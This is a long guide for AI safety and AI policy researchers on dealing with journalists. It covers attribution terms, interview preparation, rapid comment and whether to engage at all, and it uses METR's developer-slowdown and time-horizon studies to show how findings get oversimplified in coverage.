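# Talking to journalists as an AI safety or AI policy researcher

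## How interviews and press comments work, and how to prepare

AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and AI policy researchers study how governments and companies should govern those systems. Journalists may ask either group for a one-sentence reaction to the day's news, an hour of background explanation, or information that a company would rather keep private. Researchers who agree to talk usually hope to give the public a more accurate picture or to get a proposal considered. The journalist will choose which of their words to use, shorten them and set them beside other people's.

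A researcher's first step depends on who started the conversation and why. A reporter who asks for expert comment needs someone to explain or judge a story already in progress. A researcher with a new paper or organisation may offer a reporter a story. In both situations, *How to Talk to Journalists*, a guide for people in AI safety by a journalist who covers AI, recommends almost always talking on the record, meaning the reporter may quote the researcher by name. Requests for inside information need more thought, because the reporter believes the researcher knows something an employer has not made public, and the researcher's job may be at risk.

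Chance meetings with reporters also need thought. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports a community of people trying to work out how to do the most good, has published advice for members who are approached by reporters. It warns that people at social events talk casually without realising that a journalist could quote them, and that some need their employer's approval first. It suggests thanking the reporter, declining to talk on the spot and offering another time soon. Practitioners disagree about whether researchers should give interviews at all, but they agree on much of the procedure for those who do.

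### Who controls what

Speed matters more to reporters than most academics expect. A quick reply is often the first thing reporters want from an expert, according to the *Desk Guide*, a handbook from Science Media Centre NZ, which helps journalists cover research. They then want a plain explanation of the general trend, the context and the balance of evidence. They seldom need precise figures from a published paper.

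In the handbook, science reporter Jamie Morton describes a tightly scheduled working day. He reads the overnight news at 8.30am, chooses his stories by 9.30 and starts phoning for interviews at 10. At 12.30pm the news desk asks for a one-line summary of each story, which editors discuss at 1.30. He files by 4.30. At 9pm a sub-editor, who checks and trims articles before publication, may ring him about a fact. A researcher who replies to a morning email at 5pm has therefore probably missed the story. A caveat that arrives at 3pm is also late, because the reporter would have to revise a summary the editors have already discussed.

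The reporter picks the questions and the quotes. Editors decide whether to run the story, how long to make it and what to emphasize. Other staff often write the headlines, which have to catch a reader's eye in a small space, although Morton writes his own for the website. One commenter on the Centre for Effective Altruism's guide had learned in media training that sub-editors rarely compromise on headlines, even when the reporter wants a balanced piece. Researchers control whether they talk, on what terms and in what words. They can also tell the reporter which caveats matter and offer to check facts before the deadline, as the microbiologist Siouxsie Wiles recommends in the handbook. Corrections are hard to get after publication, so the best time to clear up a misunderstanding is during the interview.

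### On the record, on background, off the record

Journalists use a handful of stock terms for what they may do with information.

| Term | What it usually allows | What it can leave unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the record | The reporter may print the speaker's words and name. This is the default. | Which of the words will appear |
| On background | The reporter may use the information without the speaker's name, under a description that both sides agree beforehand. | Whether the reporter may print exact words |
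| Deep background (rare) | The reporter may use the information without tying it to any person or organisation. | Whether the reporter has understood how this differs from the rows above and below |
| Off the record | The reporter agrees not to publish what the speaker says. | Whether the reporter may look for the same information elsewhere (usually yes) |

Newsrooms differ in what they mean by "on background", and so do the guides. *How to Talk to Journalists* defines it as keeping the speaker's name out of the article. The Environmental Protection Network's tip sheet, *Media Interview Strategies*, says it means that the reporter will not quote the speaker directly, and its definition doesn't mention the name. If a researcher has the first meaning in mind and a reporter has the second, the article could name the researcher even though both kept their word.

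Telling a reporter something off the record makes publication more likely than silence would, because the reporter can take it to a second person, confirm it and attribute it to that person. The Centre for Effective Altruism says the phrase means somewhat different things to different journalists and in different countries. Sources also often say "off the record" when they mean "on background".

*How to Talk to Journalists* recommends dropping the jargon and asking the reporter two questions: "Will you name me, and if not, how will you describe me?" and "Will you quote me or paraphrase me?" A reporter can answer both in a few seconds, and the answers don't depend on how each person defines the jargon.

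The description of an unnamed source deserves some care. "A researcher at the company" persuades readers more than "someone familiar with the matter", but it makes the source easier to identify. In a field as small as AI safety, "a former member of the evaluations team" might fit only three people. These attribution terms also cover only what the reporter publishes, so a source who wants the reporter to tell nobody about the call has to ask for that separately.

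The researcher and the reporter must agree that information is off the record before the researcher shares it. Until then, everything is on the record, so a reporter who hears a secret followed by "that was off the record" has promised nothing. Reporters keep these agreements mainly because of their professional reputation, rather than the law. A reporter who prints a remark because the request came too late will lose the source but keep most of their standing among colleagues, because they technically followed the rules. A researcher who lets a detail slip can still ask to take it off the record, but the reporter can refuse.

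The guides disagree about whether to switch between speaking on the record and on background during an interview. The Environmental Protection Network suggests giving most of the interview on background and then summarising the main points on the record. The Centre for Effective Altruism passes on advisers' warnings that switching confuses both sides, and thinks most people should assume that anything they say before, during or after an interview may appear in print. The Centre's rule is easier to follow in a first interview. An experienced speaker can switch, as long as the reporter agrees aloud each time.

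Researchers also often use embargoes and exclusives. Under an embargo, a reporter gets material early and agrees not to publish it before a set date and time. This gives the reporter time to read a paper and call other experts before the news is out. The researcher needs the reporter's agreement before sending anything, and the reporter may need to ask an editor first. In an exclusive, the researcher offers the material to a single outlet. Some researchers instead offer an outlet a head start, commonly between 30 minutes and two hours.

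Quote approval means that the reporter checks particular quotes with the speaker before printing them. It typically comes up when a reporter has agreed only to paraphrase a conversation but later wants to quote a sentence from it. Some publications forbid it. Researchers used to reviewing proofs may be surprised when a reporter refuses, but they can still offer to check a technical passage for errors and leave the wording to the reporter.

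### Preparing for the interview

A researcher can start preparing for an interview by reading the reporter's earlier articles. Reporters at business publications will ask about revenue and funding rounds, while those at technology publications will ask about the technology. Reporters who break news tend to ask more intrusive questions than those who comment on it, but they also have more practice handling sensitive material.

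Next, the researcher can ask what the story's angle is, who else the reporter has spoken to, what they have heard so far, and when the deadline is. Reporters rarely have a full list of questions to send, but they can usually name the topics. If the story concerns a study or a government document, the researcher should ask for a copy and time to read it. For broadcasts, the researcher can also ask whether the interview is live and whether anyone will be arguing the other side. Science Media Centre NZ considers it reasonable, even on a tight deadline, to ask a reporter to ring back in 15 minutes.

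The researcher then chooses one to three key points for the audience to remember. The handbook's example is an imaginary Dr Smith, an infectious disease specialist whose local hospital has an outbreak of a drug-resistant superbug. She decides what she wants to achieve and whom she wants to reach, writes three points, and condenses them into one sentence. Her first point is that nobody needs to panic, because the outbreak is confined to one ward. Support for research into new antibiotics, her actual goal, comes third. This order is sensible because she addresses the worry that made the reporter call before she turns to her own cause.

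Key points survive editing better as soundbites, which are one or two sentences that a reporter can quote whole and readers can follow without context. The Environmental Protection Network recommends short, complete sentences because editors find them harder to cut. Figures also need to be easy to follow. A listener can picture "one in every 150 women" more easily than a lifetime probability of 0.66%, though the two are nearly the same.

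Each point also needs an analogy, but an analogy can imply claims the speaker didn't intend. Comparing an AI audit to a financial audit suggests that AI auditors have settled methods, but Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes AI systems that are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A better comparison might be inspecting a type of building that nobody has built before. Trying the analogy on a friend outside the field will show whether it works.

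The researcher should also decide what not to discuss. A plain refusal ("I don't want to talk about that") works better than dodging, because a reporter may rephrase a dodged question and ask it again ten minutes later. In high-stakes interviews, some reporters bluff. If a reporter asks "why do you think the CEO fired them?", a source who starts to explain the reasons can confirm that there were firings. Other reporters stay silent after an answer so that the source will keep talking. Most interviews involve none of this, and much of what researchers consider sensitive doesn't interest editors.

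The last step is to be clear about the limits of one's expertise. Guides disagree about how strictly to stay within them. The Centre for Effective Altruism wants people to speak only on subjects they know and to refer other questions elsewhere. Science Media Centre NZ suggests that knowing more than the reporter may be enough, though Wiles's tips in the same handbook include telling the reporter at the outset what one's field is. AI researchers need particular care because a reporter may assume that anyone with "AI" in their job title can discuss chip exports, copyright and the inner workings of a language model. A workable compromise is to explain the basics on background, so the reporter avoids an elementary mistake, and to suggest a specialist for the quote.

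### Bridging, and phrases not to repeat

Live broadcasts leave very little time, and the presenter may never ask about the researcher's key point. The researcher can still raise it by bridging, which means answering the question briefly, using a linking phrase, stating the key point and then supporting it with a detail or an example. If a presenter asks an AI policy researcher whether robots will take over by 2030, she might reply that nobody can give a reliable date, then add "what I can tell you is that companies still test their most powerful models largely on their own terms", and finish with a recent case. Answering the question first is the most important step, because viewers have heard politicians skip questions and notice when a guest does it.

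In an ordinary interview, the same technique looks evasive, and *How to Talk to Journalists* describes it as probably too uncooperative. A clever transition gains nothing, because the reporter has half an hour, can ask again, and will print only a small part of what the researcher says. The researcher still has to raise the key points more than once, in different words, but can do so openly by saying, "There's something you haven't asked about that I think matters more."

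Even well-prepared people can end up repeating the wording of a hostile question when they answer it. Asked whether they are a "doomer", many researchers would say "I'm not a doomer". The article may print that answer without the question, so readers see the researcher using the label. In the comments under the Centre for Effective Altruism's guide, one reader gives the example of telling a reporter that people sometimes think effective altruism is a cult but it isn't, and recalls seeing that idea in a subheading of an otherwise friendly article. The guide's author replies with an invented example in which someone asks whether butter is blue. The natural answer is that it isn't blue, but "doesn't think butter is blue" is a stranger and more tempting quote than "thinks butter is yellow". She advises pausing, then stating only what one does believe.

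Science Media Centre NZ allows a little more. It tells scientists who face a conspiracy theory to acknowledge it, refute it briefly and return to their main message. Scientists can follow both pieces of advice if they refute the theory without using the other side's wording. Whether repeating a myth also makes people believe it more is a separate question that experiments can test.

### Rapid comment

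A rapid comment is a short written reaction that reaches reporters within hours of breaking news. Science Media Centres routinely gather and distribute these comments. The New Zealand centre, which has government funding and belongs to an international network, asks researchers for comments when news breaks in their field or an important paper is about to appear. It then sends the replies, which it calls expert reactions, to journalists. A reporter gets several specialists without having to find them, and a researcher can reach many newsrooms with one paragraph. The researcher also sets the exact wording in writing. But without a conversation, the researcher doesn't learn each reporter's angle and can't tell when one of them has misunderstood.

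The Science Media Centre NZ handbook recommends writing the comment as fast as possible and keeping it to a short paragraph. It should contain a personal judgement that only someone in the field could offer, with no jargon and no references for the reporter to look up. The expert should then stay near a phone, because follow-up questions are likely. The Environmental Protection Network instead urges people to get all the facts, and perhaps consult colleagues, before commenting publicly on breaking news. Nobody can get all the facts within an hour, but a researcher can read the primary document and comment only on what is in it.

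### An invented example: one hour to comment on the auditor deadline

The researcher and reporter in this example are invented, but the news is real. On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. At nine the next morning, a reporter emails a policy researcher to say that critics are calling the audits window dressing. The reporter asks whether the critics are right, and whether the researcher could send two or three sentences by ten.

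She spends the first half hour reading. The deadline implements an accord that the companies signed in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord calls for an independent outside auditor to assess whether each company's safety controls work, and that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The accord names no auditors, according to *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (Human Resources Director, 2026). She also notices that the new dates cover hiring the auditors but not completing their work, a gap that *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) would report two days later. Then she writes a first draft.

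> It's an encouraging step towards accountability, and I wouldn't call it window dressing, but much will depend on how it's implemented and whether stakeholders keep talking to each other.

Nobody could prove this wrong, and it would offend no one at the six companies, but readers would learn nothing about the audits from it. A reporter could use only the first sentence, and quoting it would attribute the critics' phrase to her. Annoyed, she tries again.

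> This is a sham. The companies have picked friendly auditors to mark their homework, and not one of their models will be any safer for it.

That quote would get into print because it is short and vivid and takes a side. But she has no evidence that the companies have picked any auditors, and she can't know what the audits will achieve. If a company names a respected auditor the following week, the quote will still be online. Her third draft keeps the short sentences and drops the claims she can't support.

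> Six AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of December, but nobody has set a date for the audits to finish. The public learns very little from an audit if the company decides what the auditor may look at. Each company should publish its auditor's name, what that auditor can test and when the results are due.

Replacing "implementation" with the missing finish date gives the reporter a fact to check and perhaps a question to put to the White House. "Promised" signals that the commitment is voluntary, though a hurried reader may miss it. The second sentence draws on *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026), which argues at more length that audits produce information for others to act on and that their value depends on the auditor's independence, access and methods. Her quote keeps only access, the easiest of the three to picture. The "if" is fair to companies that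 may yet give their auditors full access, but it makes the quote tamer than "sham". The third sentence turns a complaint into a request that readers can later check.

She has also left out the strongest point in the accord's favor, that it asks for independent auditors and for board committees to oversee the whole arrangement. She will mention this if the reporter calls back.

Finally she reads each sentence as though an editor had deleted the other two. The first is a fact the reporter could write without her, so it's the most likely to be cut. The second and third each make sense alone and give her opinion. At 9.50 she sends the comment on the record, with her job title as it should appear, her phone number and a link to the White House statement.

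## Whether to engage: what experienced sources and advisers say

The researcher in that example never considered ignoring the reporter's email. Some experienced people would have told her not to reply until she had some training, and others to call the reporter for a chat.

### Three kinds of advice

In its guide, the Centre for Effective Altruism calls interviews "very risky" for anyone, in any field, who lacks media training and practice. The staff member who wrote it compares an interview to a talk on a stage, with an audience of up to millions and a permanent recording. Most people would rehearse a talk like that, but they don't rehearse for an interview because a one-to-one conversation feels private. She expects only some people to find the preparation worth their time.

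The Centre has its own reasons for caution. Its reputation depends on the wider movement's, so a stranger's clumsy interview harms it too, while it never learns of the interviews that people turned down but that would have gone well. Its evidence is also skewed, because the ten groups or individuals who had contacted it that year were all deciding whether or how to take part, and somebody who gave an interview and liked the article had no reason to write in.

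*Why Talk to Journalists* (November 2025) gives nearly the opposite advice. It is a companion to *How to Talk to Journalists*, by the same journalist, who posts as utilistrutil. It argues that if a researcher's plan depends on companies, policymakers or the public doing something, news stories are a way to reach them. It also argues that researchers who keep quiet leave reporters with the least scrupulous sources, such as company publicists, and that a single quote can turn an article towards the larger risks of AI, because the reporter may not have seen the connection or may lack the authority to state it.

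One example is a CNN article about a suicide involving ChatGPT, in which an anonymous former OpenAI employee described an intense race between AI companies. The quote broadens the story from one death to competition across the industry, but it doesn't mention human extinction, and nobody knows what CNN would have printed without it. A commenter on *Advice for journalists* points out that a reporter whose first expert declines will usually look for another. The value of giving a quote therefore depends on who would otherwise give one. If that person is a careful colleague, the researcher loses little by declining.

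The author, a working journalist, worries less about misquotation than most researchers do, because journalists hate being wrong, experienced ones understand the subject better, and a misquoted source may still have improved the article. When a reader asked whether the occasional error might fall on the most important point, the author replied that errors tend to occur where nobody looks closely, such as in the sentence explaining how a language model works. The author is well informed but needs sources, and mostly deals with people who agreed to talk, so may never hear from those who regretted it and stopped answering.

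A bolder version of this advice, *Keep Making AI Safety News* (2023), urges AI safety communicators to accept any coverage and worry less about choosing their words. It cites Pete Buttigieg, the small-town mayor who became nationally known in the 2020 presidential primary by giving interviews to almost anyone. One commenter objected that interviewers push guests into roles, such as enemy of the AI companies, and that the post doesn't address what happens if the subject becomes partisan. The comparison to a candidate seeking name recognition is also weak, because a researcher needs people to trust her judgement.

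In *Talking to journalists*, Katja Grace, a researcher known for surveying AI experts, describes talking to reporters as much as possible, with no particular agenda, and answering their questions. She has spoken to perhaps hundreds and can think of about two cases that felt unfair or unfriendly. Even so, she doesn't know whether she can recommend her approach, because she doesn't understand why it works for her. Perhaps she tolerates risk better than other people, or reporters find her likeable, or they can tell when a source treats them as an enemy.

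She also suspects that people expect different things, so others call lying what she calls imperfect summary. A story in the comments on *Revisiting EA's media policy* (Arepo, 2022) fits that theory. A woman in Seattle recalled a reporter asking whether opera outreach mattered more than malaria nets. The printed quote reflected her opinion, but she felt it made her sound stupid. Two other commenters thought she or the movement came across fairly well.

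Grace gains little by persuading others to follow her example, so she has less of a stake in the question than the Centre or the journalist. But hers is only one person's experience, and people whose first interview goes badly rarely go on to give hundreds. Another commenter, Dawn Drescher, stopped talking to journalists after one attended two meetups in Berlin, seemed genuine, and then wrote an article making fun of the group.

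Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was the harshest critic in the same discussion. He wrote that almost everyone he knew who had accepted such interviews over ten years regretted it, because journalists twisted their words and left them no way to object. When challenged, he agreed that he had probably heard more about the bad cases. Sebastian Schwiecker, who founded a German organisation that directs donations to effective charities, reported only positive experiences with the 20 to 30 journalists he had dealt with in three years. He had turned nobody away and never asked to go off the record. He warned that his subject was easier than most. Giving to present-day causes takes less explaining than the risk that AI might kill everyone.

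Some of this disagreement disappears if you separate the source's interests from the field's. An interview can embarrass the person who gives it and still leave readers better informed. Arepo guesses that talking to journalists benefits the world more often than it benefits the person talking. Another commenter, Devin Kalish, thought the articles that best reflected the movement tended to include interviews with its members, while the worst generally had none. This doesn't prove that interviews improve coverage, since people may refuse to speak to reporters who are already hostile. John Maxwell suggested, half joking, that somebody flip a coin to decide whether to accept each interview request, then compare the articles.

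Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had seen surveys in which only about 5% of people in effective altruism had joined through the media, although most people who had heard of the movement heard of it that way. He inferred that coverage brings in few supporters and perhaps most of the critics. Because coverage affects everyone in the movement, he concluded, members should decline an interview when many others think it is a bad idea. The 5% figure measures recruitment, so it is less relevant to a policy researcher who wants legislators to understand a bill.

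### The reporter at the hotel door

Arepo also describes how the EA Hotel in Blackpool, where people could live free while working on charitable projects, refused to engage with a reporter from *The Economist* who wanted to write about it. Arepo had invited him to visit, but the hotel withdrew the invitation after a friend urged it not to engage. The reporter came anyway, and the people there turned him away at the front door. He wrote that no resident was keen to talk, and ended the article with a neighbouring hotelier swearing about the noise. Arepo thinks that paragraph replaced an engaged look at the residents' work, partly because the refusal left the reporter with less material and presumably annoyed him.

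The friend, Holly Morgan, remembers it differently. She had seen no invitation. She was exhausted from running retreats in a full hotel, nobody could reach the owner, and she worried that publicity would attract freeloaders. Three days before the visit, she politely told the reporter that the hotel couldn't receive visitors. She also offered to put the owner in touch with another *Economist* journalist, whose work she trusted more. The owner eventually spoke to the reporter off the record. As for the noise, Morgan had been leading the evening activities, and she sent apology cards to the local hotels.

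Morgan doesn't know whether the reporter would have mocked them less or more if he had spent a few days inside, and Todd thinks the real mistake was agreeing to a visit at all. The episode shows that refusing an interview doesn't necessarily stop an article. The reporter had a deadline, an editor who wanted the piece that week, and neighbours willing to talk.

The hotel might have done better to agree early on one spokesperson and a short call. A commenter on the Centre's guide suggests emailing the reporter a single sentence, so that the reporter must print that sentence or nothing. But the reporter can also write that the source declined an interview. Habryka prefers to post his views publicly and let reporters quote them. He did this when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a prominent backer of effective altruism, collapsed, and he thought the resulting quotes were fine.

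The Centre's caution can change too. Shakeel Hashim, then its new head of communications, read a draft of Arepo's post, seemed to agree with many of the criticisms, and planned to work much more actively with the media. By the time Filan (2025) interviewed him in *38.4*, he was a journalist writing the AI newsletter Transformer.

### Becoming a regular source

Researchers benefit most from talking to journalists who already know them. A reporter on deadline has no time to work out who is reliable, so someone they know who answers quickly has a large advantage over a better-qualified stranger.

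A narrow, visible specialty helps reporters find the right person. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, on why academics once dismissed AI safety. It also draws on a forum post he wrote in 2023 about why safety researchers avoid academic publishing. Anyone reporting on that subject could find the post and see he was worth calling. "AI risk" is too broad to help a reporter in this way, but a specialty such as "how companies test whether a model is hiding its aims" gives them a reason to keep a researcher's number.

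Meeting journalists in person works too. At a workshop for alignment researchers, Hashim told Filan that he spent most of his time on policy and had enjoyed learning what the technical people were working on. A researcher at such an event can explain a project without asking for coverage.

Reporters often find background help more useful than a quote. *How to Talk to Journalists* gives the example of explaining to a newcomer how pretraining, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text, differs from the later training that shapes its behaviour. Referring a question to a better-placed expert also saves the reporter time.

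After an interview, the researcher can send the references they mentioned or a point that occurred to them later. Between stories, they might send a new paper with two lines on why it matters, or warn that a decision is coming. Reporters try to return the favour for tips. Their own work involves pestering people, so sources needn't worry much about writing too often. It also helps to notice bylines, because a young reporter new to a subject is very different from one who has covered it for years, as the same journalist stresses in *Read more news*.

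Regular contact with reporters can lead a friendly source to trade gossip or slander competitors, both of which *Why Talk to Journalists* lists among the reasons people talk to reporters. An outside researcher can freely send a reporter a public document, but a company employee's "occasional tip" may be confidential.

### What a source may expose

A profile writer needs personal detail. The *New Yorker* called Grace "an oversharer" and described her muddled preparations for a dinner party at her home. She found the coverage accurate and agreeable, and thinks people who want such an article to cover only a technical paper misunderstand what makes it valuable. Someone with a security clearance or a nervous employer might feel differently. They can meet the reporter at an office, keep family and friends out of the profile, or turn it down and offer an interview about the research.

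Reporters may also examine who pays a researcher and whom they know. Transformer's article traced AI safety funding to a small group of donors, led by Coefficient Giving, which had given more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024. It also described personal ties, including the marriage between the head of safety at the US government's AI testing centre and a senior adviser at Coefficient. Its sources generally thought people handled these ties in good faith, but the ties at least look like conflicts of interest. In the same passage, Transformer disclosed that Coefficient was its own main funder.

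Researchers can follow that example by disclosing a tie before the reporter finds it, for instance by saying, "You should know that the foundation behind this report also pays my salary." Even if the reporter doesn't print this, nobody can later present the tie as a discovery. If the tie is too close, such as a partner who works at the company in the story, the researcher can pass the request to somebody else.

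Employers' rules matter most to company staff. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people took on. That review covered publications, but a company that careful about papers is probably careful about interviews too. Before any reporter calls, employees should find out whether the rules cover personal opinions, background conversations and chats at conferences. Saying "I'm speaking personally" may not protect them. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, criticised the company publicly in a personal capacity and still wrote that he was possibly risking his whole career.

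*Why Talk to Journalists* encourages employees who might one day become whistleblowers to practise by having low-stakes conversations with reporters first. This would help, but the employee takes on nearly all the risk, while the reporter gains a contact. An employment contract can forbid a conversation even if the employee's name is never printed. An employee who can't get clearance can decline and suggest an outside expert.

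A reported dispute at OpenAI shows how seriously a company may treat outside communication, even when it isn't with the press. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings weren't about safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models.

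Working outside a company doesn't remove legal risk. In 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). OpenAI sent them as part of its court battle with Elon Musk and suggested that the nonprofits had links to him. It demanded one group's communications with journalists, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

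*OpenAI #15*, by the blogger Zvi, reprints all nine of OpenAI's requests to Nathan Calvin of the policy nonprofit Encode. None mentions journalists, but one asks for all communications about OpenAI's governance or structure, which would include an email to a reporter about the company's restructuring. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called The Midas Project, received a similar demand and said it asked for, "practically speaking, a list of every journalist" and other contact he had spoken to on the subject. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that such broad language is standard, that lawyers then narrow it, and that the company wanted to know who was funding its critics.

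Openness about funding wouldn't necessarily have helped. Field (2025) reported in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that the San Francisco Foundation received a subpoena even though it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. Johnston's files included confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. His lawyer advised him that he didn't have to produce everything, and he hadn't when Field wrote, but every insurer he approached for legal cover turned him down. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

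The groups in Field's article had campaigned on OpenAI's restructuring or on legislation, so a researcher who explains a paper to a reporter faces much less risk. Campaigners can reduce their risk by finding a lawyer before they need one and by writing each email to a reporter as though the company's lawyers might read it. Sensitive conversations are safer by phone, which many reporters prefer. Once a lawsuit looks likely, deleting old messages can break the law.

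## Cases from AI safety organisations: simplified findings and wrong coverage

Researchers who talk to the press are much more likely to have a careful result shortened until its meaning changes than to receive a subpoena. Two AI safety organisations have written about this happening to their work, including the parts they think were their own fault.

### Did AI slow developers down?

In early 2025, the evaluation group METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed 246 tasks on projects they already worked on, and METR decided at random which tasks they could use AI tools for. Tasks took about 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had predicted that AI would speed them up, and afterwards they still believed it had.

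In a note on how it communicates research, METR describes choosing between the chart titles "Developers Overestimate Speedup" and "AI Slows Down Developers". The evidence for the overestimate was stronger. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the true effect might have been close to nothing, but even a 2% slowdown was far from the speedup developers expected. METR also thought the overestimate was more likely than the slowdown to hold for other programmers and later models. Many of its researchers believed AI was advancing quickly and that humanity was unprepared, so they didn't want people to conclude that AI tools were useless.

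METR kept the slowdown in the title anyway, because it had measured the slowdown directly and trusted the measurement. Playing it down would have made sense only if the researchers were right about AI in general. If they were overestimating AI, the gentler title would have hidden evidence of their mistake. The result also conflicted somewhat with METR's earlier work, which made it more important to report clearly. And the gentler title's phrase "overestimate speedup" suggested that there was some speedup.

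METR expected people to share the chart without the paper, so it put the finding in the chart's title. It started from "AI Slows Down Developers" and added the developers' experience, the size and complexity of their projects, and the number of developers and tasks. It thought that with the paper's neutral title, readers would invent their own takeaway while knowing less about the study than METR did.

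A reporter's sentence rarely has room for all of those qualifiers. "AI makes programmers slower" takes a result about experienced people working on large, familiar projects and applies it even to a student starting a small app. It also leaves out the date, so it seems to cover tools that didn't exist during the trial. If a researcher can keep only one qualifier, "in early 2025" is now probably the most useful.

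In August 2025, METR began a second experiment to try to produce a newer figure. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. By then, many developers didn't want to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of developers said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers running several AI agents at once found it hard to report how long each task took.

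The experiment was therefore missing many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) thought AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 but called its data very weak evidence of how much. A researcher can tell a reporter this, but a reporter who wants a number may still print the old 19%.

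METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) described a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model. METR randomly gave each person one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A journalist could easily turn this into the headline "AI makes researchers 1.8 times faster", which would be wrong because the figure compares two AI models, not AI with no AI.

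### The time-horizon graph

METR's best-known graph, which came from earlier work, seemed to conflict with the trial. It shows the "time horizons" of AI models by release date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR pays skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then has an AI model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

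"A two-hour time horizon" sounds as if the AI can work alone for two hours. In January 2026, one of the paper's main authors published a correction on METR's site and explained that the hours measure the human labour an AI can replace. The AI usually finishes much faster.

A manager also can't safely hand over every task shorter than the horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. The January correction put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

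News reports often left out the units. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (February 2026) said that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. But doubling the time horizon doesn't double ability, even at software. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the data and found that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

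Other people used the graph to support their existing hopes and fears. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) described optimists citing it as proof that human-level AI was close, safety campaigners citing it as proof that disaster was coming, and chief executives changing strategy because AI might replace whole departments. The graph doesn't measure job losses or the chance of an AI takeover. When the original paper came out, Marcus had already complained in *The latest AI scaling graph* that social media posts were applying a result about software to tasks in general, which the paper itself hadn't done.

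METR accepts some of the blame. The paper discussed its limits at length, but METR later wished it had stated them more clearly in places such as the accompanying blog post. This is partly why METR added so many qualifiers to the developer chart a few months later.

The exact numbers are also less certain than they look in print. METR originally estimated a horizon of four hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the end of 2025, but the 95% confidence interval ran from one hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to the January correction, it was unknown whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that newer models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months.

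The trend is more robust than the 27-hour figure that reporters will want to quote. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, a systematic error in the human times could make an individual model's horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter, so a 27-hour horizon could be as short as about 12 hours or as long as about 62.

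A researcher asked about the graph might say, "In March 2025, the best AI had an even chance at a software task that takes a skilled person an hour. Now it has an even chance at one that takes three working days." This keeps the field, the success rate and the time a skilled person would need, and gives the reporter a comparison that readers can picture. It leaves out that the tasks are tidier than most real work, so she should say that next, though it may not make it into the article.

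### The case for being blunt

METR says it generally puts accuracy ahead of influence and avoids designing evaluations just to provoke an emotional reaction. It also thinks communication that looks more like advocacy can have a place.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone unless governments stop its development, has openly chosen advocacy. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI set out to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It reasoned that lawmakers would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that the danger was lethal. Its leaders later published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

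An editor who cuts MIRI's message to one sentence does little harm, because MIRI believes that sentence. Adding hedges to sound respectable would misrepresent its view. METR's findings, however, are no longer true without their conditions. METR also depends on people with opposite views of AI trusting its measurements, which they might not do if it sounded like a campaign. So a researcher can be blunt about a conclusion she holds without conditions, such as "Companies shouldn't build this", but any number she offers in support probably needs a confidence interval.

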